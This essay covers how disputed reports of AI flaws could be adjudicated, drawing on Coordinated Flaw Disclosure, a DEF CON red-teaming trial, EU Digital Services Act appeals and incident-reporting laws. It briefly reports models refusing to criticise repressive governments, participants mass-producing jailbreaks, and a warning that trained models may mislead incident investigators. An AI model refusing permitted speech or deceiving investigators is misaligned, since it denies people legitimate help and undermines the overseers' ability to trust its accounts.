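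Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a vendor can reject a valid report by claiming that its system's error rate is normal, which nobody outside the company can verify. But a reporter can collect a biased sample that makes a sound system look broken. Only someone who can see both the reporter's examples and the vendor's data can tell which has happened.

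### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues argue that the vendor should not have sole authority to decide whether a flaw exists. Their framework, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, has four main parts.

The first is an extended model card, a public document in which the vendor states what the whole system is for (its intent) and what its limits are (its scope). In the framework's example, the card for a malware detector promises a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for every customer with more than 100 devices. A customer who measures a false positive rate of 0.01 can then show that the vendor broke its promise. The framework defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the stated intent and scope, so the same output could be a flaw in one product but not in another.

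A vendor could keep failures from counting as flaws under this definition by promising very little. The second part, a "common use" clause, is meant to prevent that. Once a use passes some threshold, such as a set percentage of users, the vendor has to add it to the card and accept reports about it. The paper doesn't specify the percentage. If the threshold were 5% and 8% of the pharmacy chatbot's conversations concerned children's doses, the pharmacy could no longer call those doses out of scope.

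The third part is automated verification. Reporters submit their prompts and outputs in a standard format, and software checks whether the problem exists. The vendor keeps the examples and reruns them periodically, because a later version may bring the problem back.

The last part is an independent panel that hears appeals. The vendor first checks whether the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behavior violates the card. It can reject the report or ask for more data, and the reporter can appeal any rejection. The panel may ask the vendor for confidential data to check whether the reporter's sample was biased. If the complaint concerns a common use that the card omits, the panel can recommend a change to the card, an interim safeguard or public disclosure.

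Software security already has bodies that handle disputed reports. MITRE settles disputes over CVE numbers, and the bounty platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne both offer a form of appeal or mediation. Since these platforms host programs for OpenAI and Anthropic, some people who report AI problems may already be able to appeal or ask for mediation. But a mediator who applies a bounty program's rules can't do much for a parent whose complaint falls outside them.

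The framework's main weakness is that the vendor writes the card. An honest company that writes a detailed card is open to many more valid reports than a competitor that writes a vague one. Cattell and colleagues call the card for one of Mistral's models too sparse for this process. The common-use clause helps, but applying it requires measuring how people use the system, which normally only the vendor can do.

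### The trial at DEF CON

No AI developer appears to have adopted the whole framework. The closest anyone has come is a two-day trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, which *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

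The plan was for independent experts to mediate disputes. Instead, staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, decided them, and volunteers helped participants argue their side. So the trial tested model cards and structured reports, but it provides little evidence about an independent panel.

It did show how much work adjudication takes. The panel treated each report as a small scientific paper and sent most back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a participant had found one bad answer of a known kind but not shown that the system failed systematically. The organizers had logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide the attempts in which the system answered well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

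The panel also changed its rules during the event, adding $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside the $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for $50 each, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying for single examples of these. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original rule and the later change, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350.

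Another participant noticed that OLMo's card seemed to support using the model for legal advice, and showed that the model gave such advice readily and sometimes invented it. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. The change warns careful users but did not make the model any better at law. If a developer may close a report by editing the card, the panel should record whether the developer changed the model or only the card.

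Longpre and colleagues leave the ruling on a disputed report to whoever receives it. Some of them, including Ghosh and McGregor, are also involved in the later FLARE-AI project.

### The Digital Services Act, step by step

Social media companies have much more experience with outside review, because the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires it for content that people post on platforms. The law's review procedure doesn't generally apply to an answer a chatbot gives in a private conversation, but it is a useful model.

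1. **Notice.** Anyone can tell a platform that a post is illegal. The notice should explain why and say exactly where the post is. The platform has to acknowledge it and tell the sender what it decided.
2. **Reasoned decision.** If the platform removes or restricts a post, it has to tell the person who posted it which rule it applied, on what facts, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.
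3. **Internal complaint.** Both the person who posted and the person who sent the notice have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software.
4. **Out-of-court settlement.** Either of them can take the dispute to a certified independent body. Its ruling does not bind the platform, and both sides can still go to court.

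A certified body needs expertise and independence. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it also has to work quickly and cheaply, publish fair rules of procedure, and report every year to the regulator that certified it.

legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms* explains that a national regulator can name an organization a "trusted flagger" if it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of every online platform, and submits notices "diligently, accurately and objectively". The platform has to give a trusted flagger's notices priority and handle them without undue delay, though it doesn't have to agree with them. A poison control center could do the same job for reports about wrong doses. Independence from every AI developer would matter, since a developer could otherwise fund a group to report its rivals.

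The Act also requires a platform to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from someone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones, but only after a warning. This is cruder than weighting reporters by their record, and the words "frequently" and "manifestly" are important because they protect people who make honest mistakes. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers 153 appeals that Tumblr received in the second half of 2025 from people who had supposedly reported content. Of these, 144 were invalid because they did not appeal a decision on an earlier report. Most of these people had probably misunderstood the form. An AI developer should likewise suspend someone for repeatedly inventing conversations that its logs contradict, but not for filing reports that its staff failed to reproduce.

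### What reversal rates measure

Platforms often reverse their decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and won 30% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that handle disputes, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

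| Route | Period | Cases | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' internal complaints | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Settlement bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after reviewing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

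The last two rows differ because of default decisions. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour without seeing it. It made 7,378 such decisions, 72% of the total. A default decision doesn't show that the platform was wrong, so 59% is the more informative figure.

Reversal rates depend on which decisions people choose to appeal, so even a rate of 59% doesn't mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Suppose platform A makes a million decisions and 2% are wrong. If users appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, a perfect adjudicator will receive 17,800 appeals and reverse 8,000, or 45%. Platform B gets 10% of its million decisions wrong, but its users have little faith in appeals and challenge only 10% of the wrong decisions, along with 2% of the right ones. The adjudicator will reverse 36% of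 these appeals, a lower rate than platform A's even though platform B makes five times as many mistakes.

Selection is stronger when organized groups submit the cases. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about 2,160 posts that platforms had left up, roughly half of them submitted by three organizations that look for hate speech. It sided with those organizations 68% of the time. In another batch, about racist comments after a football match, it overturned all 20 decisions it reviewed. These groups were good at finding mistakes, but their success rate is weak evidence about the posts they did not submit.

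The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, takes far fewer cases. Its case numbers for 2026 run to at least 31, and five of those belong to a single decision about a banned account. The Board doesn't appear to have published an overall reversal rate for 2025 or 2026, and such a rate would be even harder to interpret because the Board picks its own cases. According to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, some decisions also concern posts on which Meta had already reversed its own decision after the Board selected the case.

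### Power, money and access to evidence

Meta has to implement the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the Board can hear only a tiny share of disputes. The Board's broader recommendations do not bind Meta. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but a response does not always mean that Meta agreed.

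Appeals Centre Europe hears thousands of cases but can't enforce its rulings. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the disputes from the three organizations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Its decisions took 65 days on average, and by then most people have stopped looking at a post.

The Centre also depends on platforms for evidence. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content. Privacy can also be an obstacle. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* quotes YouTube's objection that the Centre lacked the safeguards for sharing user data. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

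Any panel for AI would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because it would be reviewing private conversations, such as one with a chatbot about a sick child, rather than a suspended account's posts, which may already have been public.

Somebody also has to pay the adjudicator. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board. RTÉ reports that the centre would later charge platforms a fee for each case, while users paid nothing. Such fees give platforms a reason to settle good complaints early, but they also give the adjudicator a reason to attract cases and perhaps to please the people who bring them. If each dispute cost an AI developer $100, a competitor could cost it $100,000 by organizing 1,000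 free appeals. A panel could reduce this risk by combining disputes about the same flaw and charging for them once.

### A disputed dose

Suppose the parent who complained about the pharmacy chatbot has a session identifier and the pharmacy has agreed to a process like the European one. All the figures are invented.

The parent reports the answer and gives the child's weight. The pharmacy acknowledges the report, finds the conversation in its logs, and confirms within a week that the chatbot recommended an adult dose. But it calls this an isolated error and notes that its website tells customers to check doses with a pharmacist. Because the pharmacy gave reasons for its decision, the parent knows what to challenge.

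The parent complains, and a second employee reviews the case. This employee sends the question 20 times, gets no wrong doses, and upholds the rejection. The parent then appeals to an independent panel.

The panel asks for a random sample of 2,000 conversations about children's doses, with names removed. A pediatric pharmacist reads them and finds 30 wrong doses, a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 2.1%. At that rate, the second employee's test had a 74% chance of finding no wrong doses. The pharmacy promised in its model card that fewer than one in 1,000 answers would give a wrong dose, so the panel rules that the chatbot has a flaw.

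The pharmacy blames the company that supplies the underlying model. Before publishing anything, the panel lets the supplier respond. The supplier shows that its model normally asks for a child's weight, and that the pharmacy had used hidden instructions to keep the model's questions to a minimum. Without this step, the panel would have blamed the wrong company.

If the chatbot had 40,000 such conversations that year, about 600 probably contained a wrong dose. The panel recommends that the pharmacy warn those customers at once, and gives it 30 days to fix the instructions before the panel publishes the details. It leaves a court to decide whether the answer made the child ill.

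| Party | Rights | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An acknowledgment, reasons, a free appeal, and protection from losing an account for complaining | Cannot read other customers' conversations |
| Pharmacy | To see the evidence, keep trade secrets from the public, and fix the flaw before the details appear | Cannot delay a safety warning |
| Model supplier | Notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it | Sees only the parts that concern its model |
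| Other customers | A warning if they may have received a wrong dose, and removal of their names from the evidence | Cannot veto a review of anonymized records |

Reporters need protection against losing their accounts because a developer can suspend a tester without admitting why. In a 2026 case about a banned Instagram account, the Oversight Board raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts. A ban may harm a customer who depends on one AI system for work even more than it harms an Instagram user.

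### Where the comparison with content moderation fails

A content moderator judges a post whose text stays the same. Two reviewers may disagree about whether it is hateful, but both read the same words. Someone ruling on a report of AI misbehavior can judge a logged answer the same way, but to decide whether the system has a flaw, they must judge how it tends to behave.

This requires choosing test questions and setting a limit on failures. Suppose the pharmacy promises at most one wrong dose in 1,000 answers, and the panel finds six in 3,000. That is twice the promised rate, but a chatbot that averaged exactly one failure per 1,000 answers would still produce six or more in a test of that size about 8% of the time. If the panel instead found 60 failures in 30,000 answers, the chance of such a chatbot producing at least that many would be about one in a million. The panel should therefore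 decide how much evidence is enough before it sees the results.

Averages can hide a problem too. The chatbot might perform as promised on average and still give wrong doses in 3% of answers about premature babies. A good panel would let the reporter say which group the complaint concerns, and would test the chatbot's answers about that group separately.

The remedies also differ. Facebook can restore a photograph without affecting any other, but a change to a model's training or hidden instructions can alter millions of unrelated answers. OpenAI found this when a training reward for one optional personality spread mentions of goblins to other answers. The panel would have to check that the repair worked and caused no new fault, and its ruling might be out of date by the next release.

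Default decisions don't work well for reports of AI misbehavior either. If a platform fails to send the Centre a disputed post and the Centre rules for the user, the worst likely result is that a bad post goes back up. A default ruling that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses would be a public statement about a fact nobody had checked. It would also reward anyone who filed invented complaints against a developer that kept poor records. A panel could instead publish that the developer had failed to supply evidence, without saying that the report was true, and refer the failure to a regulator.

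Outside bodies can study models' tendencies without the developer's help if they choose the questions themselves. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Oversight Board study that found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments. Such a study can compare companies fairly, but it doesn't resolve a dispute about what one user saw.

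The Oversight Board may want a larger role. Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) describes it as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, and in October the Board addressed an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Its experience with Meta is relevant, but it could itself be chosen to provide the oversight it recommends, so developers and regulators should get advice from others too.

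### What the law offers the public

Most new AI laws require companies to report incidents to governments, but they offer much less to a member of the public who wants a ruling on a disputed report.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act allows any person or organization to complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority has to take complaints into account in its supervision, but this does not give complainants a right to a decision on each one. A complainant would also have to allege a breach, and a wrong answer from an AI system is not always one.

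California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The definition covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. The parent could submit a report, but a pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose would not qualify as a critical safety incident.

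New York's RAISE Act also concerns critical harms from the most advanced models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) explains that the act requires developers to adopt safety protocols, tests, audits and reporting processes, and creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. New York revised the act to follow California's law more closely, so it may accept public reports of similar events, but these would be rare catastrophes or near catastrophes.

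Even companies can be unsure what they must report. LawAI, which analyzes AI law, asked whether a breach at the AI company Hugging Face triggered the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, and concluded that the answer "seems far from clear".

China has gone further in one respect. Wei and Heim note that since August 2023 it has required generative AI providers to give users a channel for reporting problems. Jianghan still complained about Yuanbao on social media, and a required channel doesn't help much if people expect a faster answer elsewhere.

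A regulator that ruled on every complaint would also have trouble getting companies to volunteer information. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely try both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them, because companies that fear a fine stop coming forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers. An AI regulator could similarly keep companies' voluntary reports separate from public complaints, and use its legal powers only for the complaints.

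Matias and Zhang, who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, published their memo on New York's law in October 2026. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor basis for regulating AI agents, and that the state should also consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also say the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend cheaper reporting and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest.

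Open models complicate the choice of adjudicator because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, so its developer may never see the conversations. If the pharmacy chatbot ran on an open model, only the pharmacy would have the logs, and a law that put duties only on the model's developer would not help the parent get them. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys a system.

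They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead people investigating incidents. A panel should therefore not accept a chatbot's own explanation for a dangerous answer, just as the FTC should not accept three versions of ChatGPT as witnesses to a theft.
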